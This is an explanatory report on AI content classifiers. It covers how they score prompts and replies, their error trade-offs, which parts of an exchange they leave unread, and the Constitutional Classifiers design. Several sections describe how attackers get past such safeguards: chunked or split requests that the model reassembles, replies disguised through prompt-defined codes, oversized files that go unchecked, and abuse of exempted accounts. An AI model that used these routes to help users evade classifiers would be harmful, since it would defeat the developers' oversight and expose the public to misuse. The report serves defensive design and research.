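# What AI content classifiers leave unread: partial inspection, surface cues and the cost of full coverage

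## What is a content classifier, and where does it sit?

A content classifier is a model that scores text, images or other material against a written policy. Companies that offer chatbots, coding assistants and similar products put classifiers around their main AI model, called the guarded model, to catch people who try to misuse it, for instance to write malware or to plan an attack with a pathogen. The guarded model writes the answers, and the surrounding software uses the classifier's score to let an exchange through or stop it. Anthropic uses this arrangement for biology on its model Claude Fable 5. The company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the classifiers as small automated systems that detect harmful output and requests for restricted biology work.

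Websites had automatic moderation tools long before chatbots. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Meta, gives several reasons why these tools work poorly for chatbots. They did not distinguish between a user's request and an AI system's response, which need different checks. Each tool enforced one fixed policy. Developers could reach the tools only through an online interface, so they couldn't retrain them for their own products. The tools also used small models.

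### The path of one request

Suppose a nurse opens a hospital's AI assistant, attaches a PDF of a patient's blood results, and asks whether a new drug could explain the high potassium. Along with the question, the guarded model receives a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and is placed before every conversation. The software also adds the text of the PDF, any earlier turns of the conversation, and perhaps web search results. The model uses all this to write its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

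An input classifier reads what goes to the guarded model, before the model replies. An output classifier reads what the model writes. Some systems also check the traffic between the model and outside tools such as search engines and databases. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four places where a developer can switch on a check: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checks apply only to agents, which are systems where the model acts through tools.

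Products differ in how much of the nurse's request a classifier reads. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 cover everything the model reads, including files, web results, stored memory and material from connected services. So a sentence in the PDF can trigger a block even though the nurse didn't type it. The block can come before the reply begins or partway through it.

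OpenAI's developer guide *Moderation* explains that if an application streams a reply to the screen as the model writes it, the moderation scores arrive only after the reply is finished. A developer who wants to check the text before users see it has to hold it back until the scores arrive.

### From text to score to decision

In an example from the same guide, OpenAI's moderation model takes in a single frame from a war film and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories. The model flags the frame for violence, which scores 0.86, but not for graphic violence, which scores 0.38. The results differ because a classifier flags content only when the score is above a certain level, called a threshold.

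The score expresses the model's confidence that the content belongs in the category, not how much damage the content could do. Its reliability varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment on a measure that summarizes accuracy across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Part of that gap may come from how common each category is in the test data, but a developer would still be unwise to assume that 0.8 means the same thing in every category. The meaning of a score can also change over time, because OpenAI keeps upgrading the underlying model, and it warns that developers who set their own thresholds may have to reset them.

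What happens after a flag is a separate choice. The software can do any of the following:

- allow the exchange anyway;
- block it;
- send the request to a weaker model;
- log it;
- refer it to a person.

Anthropic's own apps send flagged requests to a weaker model by default and notify the user. A flagged biology request to Fable 5 goes to Claude Opus 5, and a flagged request about offensive hacking techniques goes to Opus 4.8. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up this fallback themselves; otherwise the request just stops. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, the API reports both a classifier's block and the model's own refusal as "refusal", with a separate field to show which classifier blocked the request.

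OpenAI advises developers to treat classifier scores as signals for their own policy instead of blocking automatically. One reason is that an appropriate refusal can trigger a flag because it mentions the harmful request. Microsoft offers a similar choice for models, with controls that can either annotate content or both annotate and block it.

### Five kinds of classifier

The crudest kind of content classifier is a keyword rule. Amazon's cloud platform still offers one, described in AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations*. The developer supplies up to 10,000 words or phrases, each at most three words long, and the filter looks for exact matches in prompts and replies. When it finds one, it either blocks the text or only reports the match. It uses no score or threshold. The rule is easy to understand and takes little compute, but it misses any synonym that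 isn't on the list.

Small encoder models are a large step up. An encoder processes a whole text at once, interpreting each word in light of the words on both sides, and returns a label instead of writing anything. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, a study from the consultancy PwC, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the Ettin encoder to recognise harmful replies. The smaller version has 150 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by current standards, and could process a conversation in a few thousandths of a second.

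A fine-tuned language model is an ordinary text-writing model that developers have trained further on labelled examples until it writes verdicts. Two examples are Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety, which can write out its reasoning before it gives the verdict. Such models can behave very differently from one another. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library for running them, publishes error rates for both families on XSTest and OR-Bench, two sets of prompts that test for needless blocking. Its page *Llama Guard* reports that the older Llama Guard 3 wrongly flags 2.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest and 12.6% in OR-Bench. Its page *Nemotron Content Safety* reports 26% and 67.4%.

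A prompted language model is a general model used as a classifier without special training. The developer gives it the text and instructions for spotting violations, then reads its answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash this way to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Eight other sets of instructions produced no significant improvement. This method is expensive because a second model of similar ability has to read everything the first one reads.

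A linear probe avoids most of that expense because it doesn't read the text at all. While the guarded model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, at every token. The probe reuses them. Write x₁ to xₙ for the activations at the n tokens of a prompt. In the version that Kramár and colleagues take as their starting point, the probe multiplies each x by a list of learned weights w, averages the n results, adds a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1 with a standard S-shaped function σ. The system flags the prompt if

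σ(average of w·xⱼ + b) > τ

where τ is the threshold. That is all the arithmetic there is.

Probes are in commercial use. Anthropic describes a safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers++, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more compute. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes now running in Gemini. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added activation-reading classifiers to the safeguards of its GPT-5.6 model.

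### What Llama Guard takes in and gives out

Llama Guard is worth a closer look because Meta publishes both the model and its exact input format. Inan and colleagues built the first version in 2023 by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on part of a set of about 14,000 prompts and replies, which Meta's in-house red team had labelled by hand. (A red team tries to make a system fail, with permission, so that its developers can repair it.)

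Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes an input to Llama Guard 4 with four parts. The first part is the task, which names the role to judge, either the user or the AI agent. The second part is the policy, a numbered list of categories. The default list has fourteen, from S1 (violent crimes) to S14 (abuse of tools that run code), and developers can rewrite the descriptions or include their own categories. The third part is the conversation, including any images. The fourth part is an instruction to judge only the latest message from the role named in the task.

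Llama Guard outputs only "safe", or "unsafe" followed on a second line by the codes of the categories that the message violates. A request for help with a fraud scheme would get "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes.

Meta has developers use Llama Guard to judge the user's message without the agent's reply, but to judge the reply together with the message that prompted it, because the message supplies context. When it judges a reply, Llama Guard is therefore an exchange classifier, meaning one that reads the message and reply together. Meta optimised it for English, and it isn't designed to judge an image without accompanying text.

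Even a one-word verdict has an underlying score, which a developer can compare with a threshold if the software exposes it. A language model picks each token by assigning probabilities to the candidates, and Inan and colleagues use the probability of the first token as the score. If the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.3, it will normally write "safe", but a cautious developer could set the threshold at 0.2 and flag the message. The wrapper on Mozilla.ai's page *Llama Guard* returns the verdict and the codes without the score, so a developer who uses it has no threshold to adjust.

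### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless exchange that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. In an invented example, the same classifier runs at three thresholds over 1,000 exchanges, of which 20 are harmful and 980 harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, let through (false negatives) | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, let through |
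|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 98 | 882 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 960 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 978 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches three more harmful exchanges but wrongly flags 78 more innocent users. Raising it to 0.9 flags almost no innocent users but lets half the harmful exchanges through. The right threshold depends on how serious the harm is. A threshold of 0.9 looks sensible for rude jokes, but 98 false alarms at 0.2 may be acceptable if the classifier is screening for biological weapons.

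A smaller share of flags is correct when harmful requests are rarer, as they presumably are in most products. If the same 20 harmful exchanges are spread over 100,000 instead of 1,000, and the threshold stays at 0.5, the classifier still catches 16 of them. But it also flags about 2,040 harmless exchanges, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. This is why developers try to reduce the false positive rate by even fractions of a percent. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates, and gave the heaviest weight to false alarms on content unrelated to cyberattacks.

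Real classifiers sit at very different points on this scale. Jeon and colleagues ran several of them on 42,899 replies from four leading models. Llama Guard 4 flagged 3.5% of the replies and missed 66% of the harmful ones. The larger Ettin encoder flagged 13.4% and missed 15%. A Claude model instructed to act as a judge flagged 25.1% and missed under 1%. The differences between classifiers are large, though the exact figures may be off because the labels came from existing benchmarks and described the prompts, while the classifiers judged the replies.

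Confusing documentation can also lead developers to set the wrong threshold. Microsoft lets developers choose a severity level for categories such as violence. "Low" flags everything of low severity and above, while "High" flags only the most severe material. Yet the table that describes these settings labels "Low" the least restrictive and "High" the most restrictive, which appears to be backwards. A developer who relies on those labels and picks "High" for safety would get the weakest filter.

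Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so a developer needs a better classifier to avoid that trade-off. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules for what its classifier should catch and retrained it on new data produced from those rules. Anthropic reports that in its tests this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, and that the new classifier still generally flags harmful and dual-use research requests (dual-use research can serve both good and bad ends).

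### Why refusal training isn't enough

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but a second system is useful because jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model to give help it should refuse, can get around that training. Kramár and colleagues say current training techniques aren't robust enough to rely on alone. In Anthropic's tests of the first Constitutional Classifiers, jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against a model with no classifiers and 4.4% of the time against a model with them.

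Refusal training has improved since. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test cases are deliberately hard, so the remaining 8.5% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, but it matters a great deal when an attacker can keep trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore treats results for the model alone as a measure of one layer, and classifiers as another layer in the released product.

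The system card also explains why layers can help even when each one misses some misuse. On biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single bad answer than about persistent misuse, because it expects an attacker would need tailored help over many steps. Each step is another chance for a classifier to flag the activity and for the company to ban the account.

A small classifier is also practical because a company can start with a very broad one and retrain it in weeks while the guarded model stays in service. Anthropic says it deliberately started with a broad classifier for Fable 5, because waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed general release by weeks or months. The model came out sooner, but biologists had questions blocked.

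## Which parts of an exchange can go unread?

A content classifier checks only what the surrounding software passes to it, and the model it guards often receives more. Partial inspection means checking only some of the content that passes through a product. Developers often choose it to save time and money or to avoid false alarms, and the large cloud companies document many of the gaps in their own services. The gaps fall into six groups.

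| Left unread | Why a developer might choose this | What goes unjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Fields (the reply, system prompt, files, tool definitions and results, schemas) | The developer wrote them or trusts where they came from | Harmful material that enters or leaves through a document or a tool |
| Length (text beyond a limit) | Small classifiers accept only short texts, and long ones cost more to read | The end of a long document, or a meaning that spans two pieces of it |
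| Turns (everything before the latest message) | The classifier has already checked the earlier messages | A request that the user spreads over several messages |
| Media (images, audio, video) | Each medium may need its own classifier | Speech, pictures, and text inside pictures |
| Languages | Labelled examples are scarce in most languages | Requests that the classifier handles badly |
| Routes (a product, a region, a group of customers) | The check isn't available there, or the customers have a legitimate need to avoid it | Everything that travels that way |

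### Fields

The largest part of an exchange that a developer can leave unread is the model's reply. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences in India, presents two open classifiers that read only the user's prompt. Astroware acknowledges this limit and plans to add checks on replies in later releases. An input classifier can stop a request before the guarded model starts generating an answer. But across seven sets of test prompts, the smaller HaloGuard model missed an average of 9.5% of the harmful ones, and it can't catch them later by reading the reply. Astroware intends developers to combine HaloGuard with other safeguards.

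Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from many companies, lets customers configure a set of classifiers and rules called a guardrail. When the model uses tools, a guardrail attached to a request skips the tool definitions, the arguments the model writes when it calls a tool, and the results that come back. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* lists these exclusions in a table.

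If the nurse's assistant looks up the new drug in a database, the guardrail would check the question and the final answer, but not the model's query or the database record. The guardrail can still catch something harmful in the record if it ends up in the answer, but it can't catch a harmful tool call this way. For example, if a user has the model send an abusive email, the guardrail reads the request and perhaps a reply saying "Sent", but not the email itself.

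A tool definition includes a schema, which lists the information the tool expects. The descriptions in the schema are free text that the model reads like any other. The same is true of the schemas developers use to fix the format of a model's answer. Tool definitions look harmless because developers usually write them, but if a product lets its customers supply their own schemas, a classifier that skips schemas leaves some of the customers' text unchecked.

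Bedrock also leaves the system prompt unread unless the developer marks it for checking. One reason is to avoid false alarms, because a prompt attack filter looks for attempts by users to override the developer's instructions, and AWS points out that a system prompt resembles such an attempt. Skipping the system prompt is sensible if the developer wrote all of it, but less so if users can write part of it, for example to give a chatbot a personality.

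Once a developer marks one passage in the messages, the guardrail skips the unmarked ones. In an example from AWS, the user's message has two parts, an instruction to answer only with a list of songs and a request for heavy metal. The developer marks only the request, and the log shows that the guardrail read 39 of 72 characters. Developers would do well to watch that ratio, because AWS states that the guardrail skips unmarked text entirely but then describes a case in which a word filter still reads it.

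AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* gives three reasons for marking only some of the input: search results may come from trusted sources, the guardrail may have checked earlier turns, and shorter text is faster and cheaper to check. Trust in the source seems the weakest reason, since a company's own document store may contain files from outsiders. If developers using the InvokeModel interface mark nothing in order to get full coverage, the other filters read the whole prompt, but the prompt attack filter doesn't work because it needs the marks to identify the user's text.

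In April 2026 AWS gave administrators a way to overrule individual developers on which content gets checked. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* describes a "Comprehensive" setting, which checks system and user prompts regardless of what the developer marked, and a "Selective" setting, which follows the developer's marks. AWS calls Comprehensive the safer default for anyone who doesn't want to rely on developers to mark the right content.

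AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes two smaller exclusions. Guardrails don't check the reasoning that some models write before their answer, so a product that displays this reasoning displays unchecked text. Only the Standard tier detects harmful content inside code, such as in comments and variable names.

Microsoft leaves a similar choice to whoever sets up an agent. An agent's guardrail fully replaces the one on its underlying model. In Microsoft's example, an agent checks the user's input and the final output for violence but has no such checks on tools, so nothing that passes between the agent and its tools is scanned for violence.

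### Length

Every classifier has a context limit, the longest text it can take in at once. Google Cloud's Model Armor screens prompts and replies for whatever model a customer uses, and its limits have risen quickly. The *Model Armor release notes* give a limit of 2,000 tokens for all filters in May 2025. The limit for the prompt attack filter rose to 10,000 that July. Since August 25, 2026, that filter and the ones for harmful content have accepted 65,536 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, though many of the models they guard accept far more.

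Google Cloud's Model Armor also skips any file larger than 4 MB and checks only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or reply. If a text is over the token limit and the filter finds nothing wrong, it returns "execution skipped" instead of "no match found". According to an earlier version of Google Cloud's documentation, detection became less accurate beyond the limit and the service returned no error.

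A developer can get around a classifier's context limit by splitting the text into chunks and classifying each one. *July 16, 2025* (Tatsumi, 2025), a release note for the AI company Arthur's Shield software, announced a new way of chunking text for Shield's harmful request classifier and an increase in its toxicity classifier's limit from 1,200 to 8,000 tokens. Chunking covers every word, but no single verdict is based on the whole text. For example, each chunk looks fairly ordinary on its own in a long message that begins with a woman who has left her husband and ends, ten chunks later, by asking how to find out where she lives now.

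Chunking also increases false positives. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, and its errors are independent, it will flag a harmless document of 40 chunks with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The developer then has to raise the threshold, which lets more harmful chunks through.

### Turns

Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* states that the service judges each prompt and each reply separately and keeps no record of the conversation. Llama Guard receives the conversation but judges only the latest message.

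In a conversation of 20 equally long messages, a classifier that rereads everything after each new message processes 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages' worth of text. One that reads only the latest message processes 20, but it can't interpret requests that depend on earlier messages, such as "And how much for a child?", which could be about cinema tickets or sedatives.

AWS argues that a guardrail may already have checked the conversation history, but that depends on who stores the history. In many developer interfaces, the application resends the whole conversation with every request, so there is no guarantee that the earlier turns are unchanged or were ever checked. The service can either store the history itself or check all of it.

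### Media

Model Armor has screened images only since June 2026, as a preview feature. It accepts three image formats, one image per request, and only in its US and EU multi-regions. It doesn't support audio, video, or prompts that combine text and an image in one request. It extracts text from PDFs and office documents but doesn't screen the images inside them, so if the nurse's PDF were a scan of a printed page, Model Armor would apparently read none of it. It also doesn't decode text that someone has converted into another encoding.

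Microsoft's filters don't cover audio models such as Whisper, which turns speech into text. By default, Microsoft filters images at low severity and above, but text only at medium and above. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, its guardrails don't work with models that generate images or with embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. The gap for embedding models matters less, since they produce no text or images that a person could misuse directly.

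Separate classifiers for text and images would still miss some harm, because a picture and a sentence that each look innocent alone can be harmful together, as Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification*. Giving one model both may not be enough either. They trained a small classifier to recognise this kind of harm from the activations of Qwen3.5, a model that reads text and images. On harmful pairs, the classifier's average probability of harm was 0.812 with the image and 0.824 without it. So it was getting almost all of its signal from the text, even when the model had both.

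### Languages

In June 2025 Google Cloud listed nine languages in which it had tested Model Armor's filters for harmful content and prompt attacks, and warned that results in other languages might vary. Meta optimised Llama Guard for English. A classifier usually still returns a score for text in a language it handles badly, and the developer cannot tell from the score that the language is a problem. In this respect a language gap is harder to notice than a length limit.

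Until February 2026, Google Cloud's Model Armor also skipped requests when the language it detected differed from the one the developer had stated. It now uses the stated language.

Astroware trained HaloGuard on 46 languages and balanced them so that each appears in both harmful and harmless examples. If a language appeared mostly in examples of attacks, a classifier could learn to treat the language itself as suspicious and block innocent people who write in it.

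### Routes

Coverage can depend on how a request reaches the classifier. Model Armor reads PDFs when a developer calls it directly, but Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that it doesn't read them through its connection to Google's platform for Gemini models. If a customer turns on that connection for a whole project with Google's standard command, Model Armor logs violations without blocking them until the customer changes the mode.

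With AWS, by contrast, a gateway can check more than the provider's own interface. agentgateway, a program that passes traffic between applications and models, sends tool results to a Bedrock guardrail by default. When an application attaches the same guardrail through AWS's Converse interface, the guardrail doesn't check tool results. A company that tests its guardrail on one route therefore learns little about what it checks on the other.

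Some gaps come from law or geography. Customers may need their data to stay in one country, and a region may not run every filter. In early September 2026, customers with this requirement in Melbourne or Seoul could use only one of Model Armor's filters, the one for sensitive data such as credit card numbers. Melbourne gained the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks later that month. Coverage can also depend on where an agent was built. Microsoft's guardrails cover agents built in its Foundry Agent Service but not agents from elsewhere that a customer has registered with Foundry.

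Companies also exempt some customers on purpose. Microsoft lets approved customers turn filters off. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, describes users who may use models without real-time classifiers restricting the output. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might need this exemption. Anthropic vets these users by hand, considering whether the organisation is legitimate and complies with its policies, and how well the organisation protects its systems.

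The exemption leaves the riskiest subject matter with the least automatic checking, so its safety depends on the vetting. Anthropic says abusing an exemption is one way a malicious person might get sustained help, though it considers this unlikely. A thief who obtained the customer's access key could also use the exemption. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets in leaked keys, particularly keys from exempt organisations.

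### The same problem in network security

A version of this problem affected the monitors that companies placed on their networks in the 1990s to read passing traffic and raise an alarm when it matched a known attack. Data crosses a network in small packets, which the receiving computer puts back together. Computers differ in how they treat packets that overlap or contain errors. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* (1998), Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham showed that the monitor and the receiving computer could therefore reconstruct different messages from the same traffic.

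In evasion, the computer accepts a packet that the monitor has rejected. In insertion, the monitor accepts a packet that the computer rejects, and the extra data obscures the attack. All four commercial monitors tested were vulnerable.

Most gaps in content classifiers resemble evasion, because the guarded model reads a tool result, a picture or the end of a document that the classifier never received. Training the classifier better doesn't help, just as a longer list of known attacks wouldn't have helped the monitors. In a milder counterpart to insertion, the classifier reads something the model never sees, such as a page footer that the software strips out, and flags a harmless request because of it.

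AI developers are in a better position than the network engineers were. A network monitor had to predict how someone else's computer would rebuild a message, but a company that runs both the classifier and the guarded model can give them the same input, as Anthropic says it does for Fable 5. A linear probe also avoids a mismatch because it uses the guarded model's own activations, though it can still misjudge them. Developers who buy the classifier and the model from different companies can convert each file to plain text once and give both systems only that text, but they lose the pictures.

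### Block it or let it through?

Even a service with good coverage will receive content it can't read, because a file is too large or the classifier has crashed. A system "fails open" if it lets such content through and "fails closed" if it blocks it.

Microsoft's and Google's built-in filters fail open, meaning that requests go through unchecked when the filter isn't working. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request completes without filtering if the filter is down or too slow. The application still receives the usual success code, and only an error entry inside the response shows that the content wasn't checked. On Google's Gemini platform, requests continue unscreened if the Model Armor filter is unreachable, returns an error or isn't available in the region. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can occasionally expose unscreened prompts and replies. Failing open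 keeps a filter fault from taking down every product that depends on the filter.

Several makers of gateway software, which sits between applications and models, chose the opposite default. WSO2 returns an error if its call to Microsoft's content safety service fails. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* reports that the software used to ignore any filter result whose type it didn't recognise, but since version 3.14 it has blocked the request.

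LiteLLM blocks documents over Model Armor's 4 MB limit. By default it also blocks attachments that consist only of a link, because the file's contents never pass through the gateway. Some developers send all their files as links, so LiteLLM offers a setting that lets linked files through while still blocking oversized documents.

The better choice depends largely on whether the user controls what makes the content unreadable. An attacker normally can't choose when an outage happens, so failing open during one lets through a more or less random slice of traffic unchecked, most of it harmless. But users choose the size and format of their files, so if a service lets every oversized file through, anyone who learns of the limit can avoid the classifier whenever they like. Timeouts are harder to place, because a user might cause one by sending an unusually long prompt.

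If a service handled a million requests a day and one in 500 included a file too large for the classifier, blocking those requests would turn away 2,000 a day, nearly all from honest people. The service could still handle many of them if it told users what went wrong and asked for a smaller file or a different format. It could also remove the attachment and let the model answer the rest, as long as it told the user.

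When a classifier goes down, whether the service should keep answering depends on the possible harm. A homework helper can reasonably fail open, meaning it answers without the classifier, and check the stored exchanges later. Anthropic already runs more powerful classifiers after the fact, when they don't have to keep up with a live conversation. A late check can't take back an answer, but it can still let the service close an account partway through a weapons project, which Anthropic expects to take weeks or months. Failing open is harder to justify for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons, when the service could send requests to a weaker model until the classifier is back.

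Whichever default a developer picks, the software has to distinguish "unread" from "safe". Model Armor now reports the difference, but an application that checks only for "match found" will still treat a skipped document as safe.

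## What is missed when the prompt and the reply are judged separately?

A service can check every word of an exchange and still miss harm if one classifier checks only the prompt and another checks only the reply. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from January 2025, worked this way. A year later, the company reported two weaknesses in the design and described a replacement that checks the prompt and reply together.

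Llama Guard was already reading the prompt and the reply together in 2023, and *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) tested a classifier that judged whole transcripts. But separate classifiers need less compute, because a small model can handle the replies.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon without scientific training would need correct, detailed answers at nearly every step, so a jailbreak that works on one question in ten wouldn't get them far.

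The name comes from a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the classifiers should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, for example, they should block help with obtaining restricted chemicals and allow explanations of high-school chemistry. A version of Claude without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. If the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data without collecting any by hand.

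The list of harmless topics also helps the classifiers catch harmful content. Adding training examples from it improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because Sharma and colleagues set their thresholds by how many false positives they could accept. A classifier that confuses homework with weapons work needs a high threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more of the weapons work.

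The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that reads the whole input and classifies it. The output classifier has to work while the reply is streaming to the user, so after each token it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. The software cuts the reply off as soon as the estimate passes a threshold.

Training such a classifier is awkward because each example has only one label, for the whole reply. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the classifier's scores after each token. During training, the developers compare the label with a prediction at every token k:

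pₖ = (1 − ω) · sₖ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₖ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. By then the prediction is the highest score so far, which matches how the product behaves. If the scores are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply stops at the second token and the later 0.2 makes no difference. Using the maximum from the beginning can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token in each reply.

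A streaming classifier can still react too late. Sharma and colleagues tested this on about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and found that in 1.17% of them, the user would have received harmful material before the classifier stopped the reply.

### What the separate classifiers achieved

Anthropic first invited outside red teamers to attack a prototype. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report had seemed to meet that standard, but it relied on a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply.

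However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. An improved version, the one that cut jailbreak success to 4.4%, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using a sample of prompts from the red-teaming programme:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
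|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. Judging the prompt and the reply separately works well when at least one of them looks harmful on its own.

Even partial protection could greatly reduce the chance of finishing a long project. Sharma and colleagues give an illustrative calculation in which someone using an unguarded model completes each step with probability 0.95. With the classifiers, the person gets a detailed answer 60% of the time and a partial one, which gives only a 0.5 chance of completing the step, 40% of the time. The probability per step falls to 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77, and the chance of finishing 50 steps falls from about 8% to about two in a million.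 The calculation probably overstates the benefit, since it treats the steps as independent and someone could ask again after a failure.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. Its announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people got past at least one of eight questions about chemical weapons, and that one team found a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. One of the most successful strategies was to disguise the reply so that the output classifier didn't recognise it.

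### Split requests and disguised replies

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past classifiers that judged the prompt and the reply separately.

In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and hides them in a longer harmless text, and the guarded model puts them back together. The input classifier processes all the pieces but may not detect the request they form.

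In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. Some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, are recognisable from the reply alone, and an output classifier can learn to flag them. Other replies use ordinary words that the prompt has given a different meaning. Better training on replies can't solve this, because the same words could be a harmless answer to a different prompt.

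Sharma and colleagues anticipated this problem. They trained the input classifier to block any prompt meant to set up a code or to make the reply unintelligible without the prompt. But the output classifier then depended on the input classifier, which was weak against requests split into pieces.

Adjusting the thresholds doesn't help when separate classifiers score the prompt and the reply, and the software blocks the exchange if either score is too high. Suppose the prompt looks like the code that programmers paste into a chatbot every day, and the reply looks like a recipe. Thresholds low enough to catch this pair would also block many programmers and cooks. A classifier that scores the prompt and reply together can flag this combination and still allow ordinary code and ordinary recipes.

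The reply also shows whether the guarded model gave any harmful help. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), classifiers trained to spot harmful exchanges scored up to 0.885 with the reply and between 0.05 and 0.51 with the prompt alone, where 1 is perfect.

### Do disguises spoil the answer?

A disguise can make the guarded model worse at its task, because the model has to decode the request or write unnaturally while it works out the answer. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The lowest score is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

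Cunningham and colleagues were not reassured, because the gap between 32.3% and 49% suggested that attackers could find disguises that do less damage. The figures also don't measure how much ability a model loses when it writes a reply whose meaning depends on the prompt, since neither attack used one.

Earlier evidence pointed the same way. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, wanted to know how good jailbroken answers are, but instructions for a weapon are hard to grade. So they made models refuse harmless maths and biology questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get answers anyway, and marked the answers. They define the "jailbreak tax" as the share of accuracy lost:

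(accuracy without a jailbreak − accuracy with it) / accuracy without it

The tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, even among jailbreaks that got past refusals about equally often. By the same formula, the two attacks on Opus 4 had taxes of 34% and 56%.

Jailbreaks have since come to reduce models' capabilities less as models have improved. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on several Claude models. On GPQA Diamond, the average jailbreak lowered the score of the small Haiku 4.5 from 64.6% to 39.1%, but that of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort only from 92.4% to 87.3%. The jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than the previous model, Opus 4.5, did without a jailbreak (83.3%).

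Some evidence points the other way. In a preliminary test of longer biology tasks, where the model used tools and delegated work, nine jailbreaks lowered Opus 4.6's score by an average of 40%. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. Still, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks weakening a model when they argue that it is safe to release. That seems right, because developers would have to measure the loss again for every new model and jailbreak.

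### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two separate classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which works as follows:

1. It reads the prompt before the guarded model replies, and the software blocks the request if the score is too high.
2. The guarded model starts to write, and the classifier receives the new tokens in small batches.
3. After each batch, the classifier scores the reply so far together with the prompt.
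4. If the score passes the threshold, the software stops the reply. Otherwise the cycle continues until the reply ends.

The system stores the results of the classifier's first reading of the prompt, so the classifier doesn't have to process the prompt again for every batch. Reprocessing a long prompt for each check would take a great deal of computation.

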